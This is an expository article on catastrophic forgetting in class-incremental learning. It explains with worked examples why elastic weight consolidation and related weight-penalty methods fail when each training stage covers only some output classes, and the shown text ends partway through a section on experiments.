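# Catastrophic forgetting when each training stage covers only some output classes, and why consolidation methods fail there

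## The class-incremental setting and the consolidation methods

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, rapid loss of earlier learning that occurs when a neural network trains on new material. It is clearest in classifiers that learn their classes a few at a time. Suppose an engineer trains a network to read handwritten digits using only images of 0 to 4 and, once it reads those well, continues training it using only images of 5 to 9. When tested on all ten digits, the network reads the new ones well but labels nearly every image of an old digit as one of the new ones. *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning* (2021) tests this split and finer ones that introduce the digits two at a time or one at a time.

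A stage is a period of training on one dataset. Most papers call this a "task", but that word has several other meanings in the field. A stage has complete class coverage if it includes examples of every output class, and partial coverage if it includes examples of only some, as with the digits above. Earlier classes are those the network learned in a previous stage that are missing from the current one, such as the digits 0 to 4.

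Consolidation methods, the best-known family of remedies for catastrophic forgetting, estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier stages, then slow later changes to the important ones. When every stage covers all the output classes, they work well on some standard tests and poorly on others. When each stage covers only some classes, and the network isn't told at test time which stage an image came from, they barely help. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) found that these methods failed completely even on handwritten digits, a relatively easy problem.

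Psychology researchers discovered this kind of forgetting in networks meant to model human memory. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on seventeen addition facts, the sums of a single digit and 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the seventeen sums of a single digit and 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

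In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and the first pairings faded gradually. The contrast between this gradual forgetting and the rapid loss in networks prompted McCloskey and Cohen to choose the word "catastrophic", according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks trained on items one after another. McCloskey and Cohen and Ratcliff all attribute the loss to the single set of weights that the items share, which also lets such a network generalise.

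In the addition experiment, sums with a 1 run from 2 to 10 and sums with a 2 run from 3 to 11, so almost every answer from the first stage came up again in the second. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore occur without missing classes. Missing classes add a further difficulty, which may defeat a method that otherwise copes with forgetting.

### From image to answer

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers (the features) that describe it in a form useful for telling classes apart. The output layer has one unit per class. Each unit multiplies every feature by its own weight for that feature, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The total is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any real number.

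The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. It therefore mislabels an image of a 2 if another digit's logit rises above the logit for 2, even if the logit for 2 has not changed.

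Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the correct class was the one at 0.67, and about 2.41 if it was the one at 0.09. For each small batch of images, gradient descent computes which way to shift each weight to lower the average loss, then shifts it slightly. It repeats this thousands of times. Every logit appears in the softmax sum, so each image affects the outputs of all the classes in that sum, including those with no images in the current stage.

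### Three kinds of incremental learning

A class-incremental problem is a sequence of labeled datasets D₁, D₂ and so on, one for each training stage. The labels in Dₜ come from a set of classes Cₜ, and no class appears in two stages. During stage t the learner has only Dₜ, though many papers, including *Towards Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (2022), also allow a small memory of stored examples. All classes share one output layer. At test time the model receives an input with no stage label and must choose among every class so far, the union of C₁ to Cₜ. As *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) points out, the model then has to separate both classes that it saw together in training and classes that it never saw together. In the engineer's two stages, for example, it must tell a 2 from a 7 even though no batch contains both.

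Two other settings use the same kind of sequence and are easier. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish the three by what the model is given and what it must work out at test time. Their main example uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides it into five stages of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, up to 8 and 9. All three settings can use the same images in the same order, but they differ in the question the model has to answer.

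| Setting | Stage label at test time | Question on split MNIST | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is it the first or the second digit of this pair? | A separate pair of units for each stage |
| Domain-incremental | No | Is it a first digit or a second digit of some pair (that is, even or odd)? | One pair of units for all stages |
| Class-incremental | No | Which digit is it? | Ten units, one per digit, with all digits seen so far in play |

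In task-incremental learning, each stage's data still cover only two of the ten digits, but the logit for 2 never has to compete with the logit for 7, because the stage label rules out every unit except those for 2 and 3. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if a stage held a single class, the label alone would give away the answer. Forgetting can even be avoided entirely by training a separate network for each stage and using the label to pick the right one, as van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) observe in *Three types of incremental learning*.

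Domain-incremental learning removes the stage label but keeps the same outputs throughout. On split MNIST, the outputs are "even" and "odd", and every stage has examples of both, so each stage covers all the outputs. Permuted MNIST, another standard test, is naturally domain-incremental. Each stage contains all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed pattern that differs from stage to stage, and the task is always to identify the digit.

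In class-incremental learning, each training stage covers only some of the classes, and the model does not receive a stage label at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish this setting from two others by the function the model learns. With x for the input, c for the stage and y for the label within the stage, a task-incremental model maps x and c to y, a domain-incremental model maps x to y, and a class-incremental model maps x to both c and y. The class-incremental model must therefore infer the stage, at least implicitly. If a network learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, only the class-incremental test requires it to tell a cat from a cow.

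The same images can be used in either setting, depending on how they are labeled. A 0 and a 2 belong to the same class when the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, but to different classes when the task is to identify the digit. Later experiments use this to compare complete and partial class coverage on identical images.

Many papers call tests with a stage label "multi-head" and tests without one "single-head". Chaudhry and colleagues argue that single-head testing is the right kind, since knowing beforehand which few labels are possible is a big assumption. Early work on incremental learning mostly used the stage label, and *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a more recent shift towards testing without it. This difference in testing partly explains why, as van de Ven and Tolias point out, some groups reported good results for the best-known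 consolidation method while others reported dramatic failure. Real data can also be messier than any of the three settings, with stages that blend into one another or recur. Van de Ven and colleagues extend their definitions to such data streams, but researchers often study stages that don't overlap.

### Elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) takes the idea for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons strengthen and stay strong for months while it learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill. EWC similarly makes the weights that mattered for an earlier stage harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected this to leave room for new learning because a large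 network can usually solve a problem with many different weight settings, so some setting that solves stage B probably lies close to the one that already solves stage A.

With two stages, the procedure starts with ordinary training on A. When that is finished, one records the value aᵢ of every weight.

Next, one runs stage A's images through the trained network again and calculates a number Fᵢ for each weight, its diagonal Fisher information. For a given image and a given class, one takes the slope of the log-probability of that class with respect to the weight, and squares it. One then averages these squares over the classes, in proportion to the probabilities that the network assigns them, and finally over the images:

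Fᵢ = average over images x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²

If Fᵢ is large, a small shift in weight i substantially changes the network's probabilities on stage A. EWC uses Fᵢ as the weight's importance.

Then training moves to stage B, with a second term added to the loss:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary cross-entropy on stage B, and training no longer uses the images from stage A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the second term to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with a stiffness set by the weight's importance, Fᵢ. Suppose λ is 1. Shifting a weight by 0.1 then adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 100, but only 0.00005 if its importance is 0.01. Training on B can therefore change the second weight with almost no penalty.

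The experimenter has to choose the constant λ, which sets how much stage A counts relative to stage B. Varying the stiffness across weights also matters. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same stiffness, the network kept more of stage A than it did without protection, but it could not learn stage B properly.

The penalty also has a derivation from probability theory. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the correct labels, so training a network amounts to looking for the weights that are most probable given the data. For two independent datasets, Bayes' rule gives

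log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is −L_B, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information from stage A is in the middle term, the posterior, which is the probability distribution over weights after stage A. This distribution serves as the prior for stage B. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), a method called the Laplace approximation.

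*Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021) starts by expanding log p(w | A) as a Taylor series around the weights a. The first-order term is zero because a is a peak, which leaves a quadratic whose coefficients measure how sharply the peak curves. The Fisher information gives the expected curvature and takes little compute because it needs only first derivatives. Flipping the sign turns the log-probability to be maximised into a loss to be minimised, which gives the EWC penalty. The constant λ does not come out of the derivation; it is an extra hyperparameter.

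The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one entry per weight, and so treats the weights as independent.

If the Gaussian were exact, training on B with the penalty would have the same optimum as training on A and B together, whichever classes the two stages contained. Any failure must therefore come from the approximations or from training that does not reach the optimum. The quadratic approximation is accurate only near a, and the diagonal approximation ignores every interaction between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw signs that their estimate was too confident about which weights were unimportant.

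With more than two stages, one can add a penalty for each earlier stage. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that training on the fourth stage then means summing over the Fisher values of the previous three, and that large values can make later stages slow or difficult to learn. Storing separate Fisher values for each stage also takes more memory as stages are added. Chaudhry and colleagues avoid this with a variant, EWC++, that keeps a single running average of the Fisher values.

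The original paper did not explain how to calculate Fᵢ in practice, and no official code came with it. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found five versions in use. Some researchers apply the formula above to all the training images, which is slow because every image needs a separate gradient for every class. Others apply it to a few hundred images, draw one class per image at random from the network's probabilities, or use only the correct class. The crudest version, which is probably the most common because two popular software libraries use it, adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. The exact calculation did best on the harder of van de Ven's two benchmarks, and the best value of λ differed between versions by orders of magnitude. A λ copied from another paper is therefore of little use, and two results labelled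 "EWC" may come from noticeably different methods.

EWC became known for its results on problems where every stage covers all the output classes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested it in supervised learning on permuted MNIST, where every stage contains all ten digits. Plain training forgot the earlier permutations, while EWC let the network learn a long series of them with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that layers close to the output used the same weights for different permutations, and attributed this to the class labels staying the same. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, all using the same 18 outputs, one for each possible action. In a replication with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that EWC substantially reduced forgetting on permuted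 and rotated MNIST, though the network learned new stages slightly less well. EWC does not work this well on every problem with complete coverage. On the even-or-odd version of split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias measured about 64% accuracy with EWC and 59% without it. The permuted MNIST results are even weaker evidence of how EWC performs when stages leave classes out.

### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

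Two other consolidation methods appear again and again beside EWC. They keep its quadratic penalty and replace Fᵢ with a different measure of importance.

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced synaptic intelligence, which measures the importance of each weight during training. At each step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which gives the weight's share of the fall in the loss. It adds up these shares over the stage and divides the sum by the square of the weight's total change plus a small constant that prevents division by zero.

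*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) calculates a weight's importance without using the loss. Importance is the average change in the network's output (in practice, in the squared length of the output vector) when the weight shifts slightly. This calculation needs no labels, so it can use unlabelled data, including inputs the network receives after deployment.

The three importance measures are more alike than they look. Zenke and colleagues show that, for a simple bowl-shaped loss in which the weights do not interact, their measure equals the curvature of the loss, which the Fisher information also estimates near a minimum. All three methods use a quadratic penalty to pull weights towards their old values, so an objection to that penalty applies to all of them, while an objection to one importance estimate may not apply to the other two.

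### Accuracy, forgetting and the two baselines

The simplest measure of success is final accuracy over all classes, which is the share of test images from all classes that the network labels correctly after the last stage. This measure can mislead on its own. In the engineer's example, a network that labels every new digit correctly and every old digit incorrectly scores about 50%. A network with λ so large that its weights froze after the first stage also scores about 50%, because it labels only the old digits correctly. Accuracy on earlier classes, which uses only test images from those classes, distinguishes the two networks because the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%.

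In the class-incremental setting, an answer counts as correct only if the network scores the right class above every other class seen so far. The same network's accuracy on images of 0 to 4 can be high when the experimenter restricts the choice to those five digits, and close to zero when the network must choose among all ten.

Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting for each earlier stage as the network's best previous accuracy on that stage's test images minus its current accuracy on them, and then average over the earlier stages. If accuracy on the first stage's images is 0.7 after stage one, 0.8 after stage two, 0.6 after stage three and 0.5 after stage four, forgetting for that stage is 0.3. An older definition starts from the accuracy immediately after the stage itself and would give 0.2. Forgetting can be negative when later training has improved accuracy on the earlier images.

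Chaudhry and colleagues measure both forgetting and the opposite fault, intransigence. Intransigence is how much worse the network does on the newest stage than a reference model trained on all the data at once. Consolidation methods tend to trade one fault for the other, because a stronger penalty on changing weights reduces forgetting but increases intransigence.

None of these measures shows how much of the old learning survives inside the network. French describes an early attempt to measure this, the "savings" measure of Hetherington and Seidenberg, which is based on the time the network takes to relearn the old material. Networks that gave no correct answers on that material could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases where more of the old learning had been lost.

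Researchers compare each method with two baselines. The lower bound is fine-tuning, which means training on each new stage with no protection against forgetting. The upper bound is joint training, which means training on the data of all stages together. A badly tuned method can do worse than fine-tuning, and joint training is only the best one can normally expect, so neither is a strict bound. Joint training also requires keeping all the old data, which incremental learning is supposed to avoid. On class-incremental split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias measured about 20% accuracy for fine-tuning, which is what a network scores if it gets only the last pair of digits right, and about 98% for joint training.

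## Theory: why protecting weights does not separate old classes from new ones

After fine-tuning on class-incremental split MNIST, a network labels almost every image as one of the last two digits it trained on. This starts with the cross-entropy loss, which lowers the logit of every class that a training image does not belong to. If a class has no images in the current stage, nothing raises its logit again. Consolidation methods slow the fall by penalizing changes to the weights. But the outputs for the new classes still have to rise, and the penalty does not control how high they rise on old images.

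### The push on a class with no examples

For an image whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of the last term with respect to logit k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum, which is pₖ. The term −z_y adds −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. Writing yₖ for 1 if k is correct and 0 if it is not, the slope is

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

*A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) gives the same derivation and states that these slopes sum to zero over the classes. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each image pushes its own class's logit up by 1 − p_y and every other class's logit down by that class's probability. The downward pushes add up to 1 − p_y, the same size as the upward push.

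In a stage without class k, yₖ is 0 for every image, so the slope is pₖ, which is always positive. Training therefore only pushes the logit for k down, in proportion to the probability that the network currently gives class k. *Incremental Sequence Labeling* (2024) shows this proportionality for models that label the words of a sentence. The push weakens as the probability falls, but it never stops because softmax never gives a class exactly zero. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes the result as a gradient imbalance that biases the network towards new classes.

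When a stage covers every class, the images of class k keep the bias of output unit k from falling indefinitely. The bias adds the same amount to the logit on every image, so the slope of the loss with respect to it is the average of pₖ − yₖ over the stage. If class k makes up a tenth of the images, that slope is zero when the network gives class k an average probability of 0.1. If the probability falls below 0.1, the slope turns negative and training raises the bias again. When the stage has no images of class k, the slope is zero only at an average probability of zero, which no finite logit can produce, so the bias keeps falling for as long as training lasts.

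Suppose classes 1 and 2 come from an earlier stage and classes 3 and 4 from the current one. A new image belongs to class 3, but the network still gives it logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, so it predicts class 1. The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits are about 0.71, 0.10, −0.90 and 0.10.

Suppose that training changes only the output weights, that the learning rate is 0.1, and that each image's feature vector has length 1. One step changes each class's weights by −0.1 times the class's slope times the new image's features. The effect on another image depends on its similarity to the new one, measured by the dot product of their feature vectors. For an old image of class 1 with a similarity of 0.8, the logit for class 1 falls by 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.057, and the logit for class 3 rises by 0.1 × 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.072.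 In one step, class 1 loses about 0.13 of its lead over class 3 on an image that training never used.

The lead shrinks more slowly as the network learns the new image. Each step reduces it by 0.08 × (p₁ + 1 − p₃), where p₁ and p₃ are the probabilities for the new image, and this reduction falls towards zero as p₃ approaches 1. The table continues the example with repeated steps on the same new image, for an old image that also starts with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0.

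| Steps taken | New image: probability of its correct class | Old image: lead of class 1 over class 3 | Lead lost in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.91 | −2.0 | 0.01 |

The network labels the new image correctly from about step 15 and mislabels the old one from about step 21, so it gets both right for a few steps in between. The training loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the new image. Training continues past step 21 because the new image's correct class still has a probability of only about a half. By step 100 the damage has almost stopped growing, but class 3 is now as far ahead on the old image as class 1 was at the start.

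The example leaves out bias training and changes to the feature extractor, both of which usually make forgetting worse. If the biases also train, the first step reduces class 1's lead by another 0.16 on every old image, however little that image resembles the new one. Many networks also use features that are never negative. The similarity between two images then can't be negative either, so steps on the output weights can lower an old class's logit on old images but never raise it.

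### Comparisons that no stage trains

In the example, freezing the output weights of the old classes prevents the 0.057 drop in class 1's logit in the first step, but not the 0.072 rise in class 3's, because the weights for class 3 have to change for the network to learn that class. With the old outputs frozen, the network labels the new image correctly once that image's logit for class 3 passes 2. The old image receives 0.8 of the rise, so the network mislabels it once the new image's logit passes 2.5. At that point the new image's correct class has a probability of only about 0.56, so training with cross-entropy keeps raising the logit.

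Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, turn this into a general argument. Write φ(x) for the features of an image x and Aₖ for the output weights of class k. The network labels an old image of class i correctly only if

Aᵢ · φ(x) > Aⱼ · φ(x)

for every other class j, old or new. Training in the first stage establishes the inequality for the old classes j. Lesort and colleagues generously assume that the penalty then preserves all of these comparisons perfectly. Training in the second stage compares new images with the outputs. That leaves the comparison between an old image and a new output. In the first stage the output Aⱼ did not exist yet, and in the second there are no old images to multiply it by. No loss in either stage depends on whether the inequality holds, so if it is false, training has no way to correct it.

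The argument assumes that the network gains new output units when new classes arrive. Some implementations instead include all the outputs in the softmax from the start. Then training on old images does lower the new outputs during the first stage, but only before those outputs have learned to respond to their own classes. At test time, the new outputs use their weights from the end of the second stage, and training never corrected those weights on old images.

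The same gap affects the features. Lesort and colleagues describe a first stage that separates white cats from black cats and a second that does the same for dogs. Colour is enough for both stages, so neither requires a feature that tells a cat from a dog. A penalty can therefore preserve everything the network learned about cats without preserving such a feature. They call this a feature selection problem. A feature shared by an old and a new class can be useless in the first stage but useful in the second, where the network learns to treat it as evidence for the new class and may then assign old images to that class.

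They also give an example with four points in two dimensions. The first stage has the points X0 = (−1, 1) and X1 = (1, 1), each in its own class. Output weights of (−1, 0) for class 0 and (1, 0) for class 1 separate them, and the method keeps these weights unchanged. The second stage has X2 = (0, −2) and X3 = (−3, −2), and training gives weights of (1, 2) for class 2 and (−1, 3) for class 3. The network classifies each pair correctly when it chooses only between that pair's two classes. When it must choose among all four, the scores are as follows.

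| Point | Correct class | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| X1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0 or 1 (tied) |
| X3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

Lesort and colleagues point out only that X0 goes to class 3, but all four points are misclassified, and both new points go to old classes. In the usual failure, nearly everything goes to the new classes. The example differs because its second stage compares the new outputs only with each other. In ordinary class-incremental training, the old outputs stay in the softmax, so new images are compared with them, and only the comparison of old images with new outputs is missing. The example therefore shows that a model can be correct within each stage and still be wrong across all classes, but it can't be used to predict which way the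 errors will go.

Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning* (2020), extends the argument to stages whose classes overlap. If two classes never appear in the same stage, training never includes a comparison between them, even if other classes recur. A data stream can therefore contain a class-incremental problem without being described as class-incremental overall.

### The test on three datasets

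To test the argument, Lesort and colleagues trained a network in turn on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothes and KMNIST Japanese characters, three sets of small grey images with ten classes each. In one version, the network had to choose among all 30 classes at test time. In the other, it received the stage label and chose among that stage's ten classes, using a separate output layer for each dataset.

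The experiments compared EWC with a version that also stores interactions between weights in the same layer (EWC-KFAC), and with orthogonal gradient descent, which steers updates away from directions that mattered for earlier stages. The baselines were fine-tuning and a simple form of replay that kept 100 images per class. All three protective methods did clearly better than fine-tuning when given the stage label, but little better without it. In the latter case, EWC-KFAC's gain was unstable and far smaller than replay's. Replay worked well with or without the label.

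The protective methods worked when the label was available, so they must have preserved something useful but failed to provide a way to choose between stages. That fits the theory, but the comparison favours the version with labels, because Lesort and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that did best with the stage label and then used the same values without it. In a fairer test on the same datasets, reported in the thesis, Lesort tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 1,000 for each method and kept the best. Without the label, the network still forgot the first dataset almost at once.

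The thesis also includes a version in which all three datasets share the same ten outputs, so every stage covers all ten. Networks trained with EWC and EWC-KFAC still forgot a good deal, so the theory about unseen comparisons can't explain all of the forgetting on these datasets.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, measured comparisons among old classes separately from comparisons between old and new ones. They trained a network with ten shared outputs on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and tested it on images of the old digits. When the network could choose only among the old five digits, it was right 84.4% of the time with EWC and 29.8% without protection. When it could choose among all ten, it assigned 98.7% of the old images to a new digit with EWC and 100% without protection. EWC preserved most of the comparisons among old classes but almost none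 of those between old and new, as expected from Lesort and colleagues' argument.

### Interference that changes from image to image

A more accurate estimate of importance might seem to be the answer. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, argue that it is not, even if the estimate is perfect. They split the gradient from a new image into two parts. Writing ∇zₖ for the direction in weight space that raises logit k on that image, the gradient is

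Σ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇zₖ over the new classes + Σ pₖ ∇zₖ over the old classes

The sum over the new classes trains the network to tell them apart. The sum over the old classes is the interference, which lowers the old outputs because they share a softmax with the new ones. The probabilities and directions depend on the image, so the interference differs from one new image to the next.

A penalty such as EWC's depends only on the weights, so at any given setting of the weights it adds the same vector to the gradient for every image. De Haan and colleagues prove that if two new images interfere in different ways, no such vector can cancel the interference from both. Suppose a network has two weights, and the interference is (0.7, 0.1) for one image and (0.1, 0.7) for another. A penalty gradient of (−0.4, −0.4) cancels the average exactly, but it leaves interference of (0.3, −0.3) from the first image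 and (−0.3, 0.3) from the second.

The proof holds regardless of how the penalty's coefficients were obtained. Replacing the diagonal Fisher information with the full matrix still gives a single fixed vector, though a different one. The penalty also acts on the gradient after the useful part and the interference have been added together, so it can't weaken one without weakening the other. De Haan and colleagues found that training with the full Fisher matrix also failed in a network small enough for them to calculate it.

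They also derive how the total loss over old and new classes should change during a stage. Write L_A for the loss on the old stage and L_B for the loss on the new one. If training follows the gradient of L_B alone, the total loss changes at the rate

−‖∇L_B‖² − ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The first term always reduces the total loss, through progress on the new classes. The second increases it when the two gradients point in opposing directions. At the start of the stage, the weights sit near a minimum of L_A, so its gradient is close to zero and the total loss falls. Later, the gradient of L_B shrinks as the network learns the new classes, while the gradient of L_A grows as the weights move away from their old values. The total loss stops falling when the terms balance, and then rises. The small worked example followed the same sequence, with a short interval in which the network classified both images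 correctly. This derivation leaves out the penalty's contribution, so it is only a guide for a network trained with EWC.

### Whether "cannot ensure" means "cannot achieve"

Lesort and colleagues conclude that consolidation methods "can not ensure" class-incremental learning. The thesis has a stronger version, that "no regularization method can learn alone to discriminate classes from different tasks", but the proof supports the weaker one. Its central step in the thesis concerns a boundary between two groups of points when only one group is available. Suppose a flat boundary to the right of the available group separates it from the missing one. A parallel boundary to the left also has the whole available group on one side, but it does not separate the two groups. Without the missing points, a learner cannot tell which boundary is correct, though it could still end up with the correct one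 by luck.

The four-point example has such a lucky solution. It keeps the frozen weights for classes 0 and 1, and gives class 2 the weights (0, −1) and class 3 the weights (−1, −0.5). Each point then scores highest on its own output. X0 scores 1 there against 0.5 on the next-highest output, X1 scores 1 against −1, X2 scores 2 against 1, and X3 scores 4 against 3.

Ordinary training can even pass through a solution like this. Suppose the new outputs start at zero, share one softmax with the frozen old outputs, and learn from X2 and X3 together at a learning rate of 0.1. After four steps, the model classifies all four points correctly. By about the eleventh step, output 3 scores above 1 on X0, so the model again assigns X0 to class 3, and every later step raises that score. The training loss improves throughout. Gradient descent reaches a good solution, but nothing in the second-stage data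 keeps it there.

If the feature extractor happened to give old and new images no features in common, their similarity would be zero, and steps on new images would not change the output scores of old ones through the weights. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, prove a related result for a toy network that stores features as directions in a layer and reads them out linearly. If two stages activate separate sets of features, training on the second puts no gradient on the features from the first. Even in the toy network, though, weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, fades the unused features. When the stages share the same readouts, as they do in class-incremental learning, Masip and colleagues also find a term that suppresses features that predicted the earlier classes.

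Real classifiers rarely meet this condition, because digits, clothes and animals share edges, textures and shapes, and a good feature extractor reuses them. Biases are also a problem because they affect every image, whatever its features. Features that are good in the ordinary sense are not enough either, since de Haan and colleagues saw the same failure on top of frozen, pretrained features.

An extremely strong penalty is no better. If the new outputs did not exist in the first stage, EWC gives their weights an importance of zero, so no value of λ constrains them. Raising λ then freezes the old part of the network while the new outputs keep rising, as in the example with frozen old outputs. If the penalty also constrains the new outputs, a large enough λ preserves the old classes by preventing the network from learning the new ones.

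Hidekel and Raviv's analysis shows what happens between these extremes. They treat the network's outputs as linear in its weights near the old values, which is exact when only the output weights train. With a squared-error loss and a penalty that holds every weight equally, the change in the predictions on old inputs is

Δf_A = −K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B

Here r_B is the network's error on the new examples before it learns them, K_BB measures the similarity of the new examples to each other, K_AB measures the similarity of the old inputs to the new ones, and I is the identity matrix. If a single new example has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to an old input, training corrects a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the error on the new example and shifts the old prediction by 0.8/(1 + λ) of that error. With no penalty (λ = 0), training corrects the whole error and the old prediction shifts by 0.8 of it.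 With λ = 9, training corrects a tenth of the error and the old prediction shifts by 0.08 of it. With a single new example and a uniform penalty, the shift in the old prediction is therefore always 0.8 times the correction on the new example, whatever the value of λ.

EWC penalises changes to some weights more than others, so in principle it could do better by directing changes into harmless weights. Hidekel and Raviv tested this on split MNIST. They identified the few patterns of change in the old outputs that new training disturbs most, and measured how far the outputs moved along those patterns and along all the others. EWC roughly halved both movements, so it gave the vulnerable patterns no extra protection. It did this despite guarding the right weights, since its ranking of weights by importance had a rank correlation of 0.996 with their ranking by influence on the vulnerable patterns.

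### What the penalty leaves out

These results seem to conflict with the derivation of EWC, which implies that an exact penalty would have the same optimum as joint training. The exact penalty also depends only on the weights, so at any given weights it contributes one fixed vector, and de Haan and colleagues' proof applies to it in full. But the proof applies equally to joint training on whole datasets, which works well even though the old images together contribute a single gradient that cannot cancel the interference from each new image separately.

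So a mismatch on individual images is not enough to explain the failure. Training only needs the forces on the weights to balance on average, at a point where the network classifies both old and new images correctly. De Haan and colleagues accept that a penalty can counter the average interference and attribute the damage to the variation around it, but joint training has such variation too. Their proof rules out cancelling the interference image by image, which a successful method does not have to do.

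Hidekel and Raviv's method keeps a small set of old inputs together with the network's old predictions on them, and penalises changes in those predictions along the vulnerable patterns. Once the inputs are fixed, this penalty too depends only on the weights. On the split of digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, it cut the share of old images classified as new digits from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on the old digits was 93.5%. Unlike EWC's penalty, it is computed by running old inputs through the current network, including its new outputs. This supplies the comparison that Lesort and colleagues showed is otherwise missing. The result doesn't contradict their claim, which is about methods that store no old inputs.

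EWC keeps a quadratic approximation of the old loss around the old weights, and this approximation is least accurate where the new outputs matter. Suppose all the outputs share a softmax from the start and, ignoring other classes, an old image has a logit of 5 for its own class and 0 for a new class after the first stage. The new class has a probability p of about 0.0067, and the Fisher information for its logit, p(1 − p), is nearly the same. Because the network gives the old class almost all the probability, small changes in the new logit hardly affect the probabilities, and the penalty treats them as unimportant.

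If training on new images then raises that logit by 6, the network assigns the old image to the new class with a probability of 0.73, and the true loss on the image rises by about 1.3. With λ at 1, the quadratic penalty for the same change is only 0.12. The gap is even larger for the gradients that push the new logit back down. If the old image were in the training data, its loss would have a gradient of 0.73 on that logit, equal to the new class's current probability, while the penalty's gradient is 0.04.

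A larger λ would strengthen that pull, but it would also strengthen the penalty on every other weight by the same factor, making the new classes harder to learn. The full Fisher matrix doesn't solve the problem either, because it measures the curvature at the old weights exactly, and that curvature is close to zero. The large force appears only after the new output has risen, and calculating it then requires the old images or a substitute for them. Lesort and colleagues note that their conclusion agrees with the proof by Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe that optimal continual learning requires perfect memory of the past.

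## Experiments that compare partial with complete class coverage

If the missing comparisons between old and new classes cause the failure, a consolidation method that works when every stage covers all the classes should fail when each stage covers only some of them. The ideal experiment would change only the coverage. No published experiment quite does that, but they have different flaws, so the results of one often resolve a doubt about another.

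### Shuffled digits and split digits

Kutalev (2020), in *Natural Way to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, ran the comparison on MNIST with four consolidation methods, which combine two measures of importance with two ways of using it. One measure is EWC's Fisher information. The other is Kutalev's own, the average strength of the signal that passes through a connection:

Sᵢ = average over images of |xᵢ · wᵢ|

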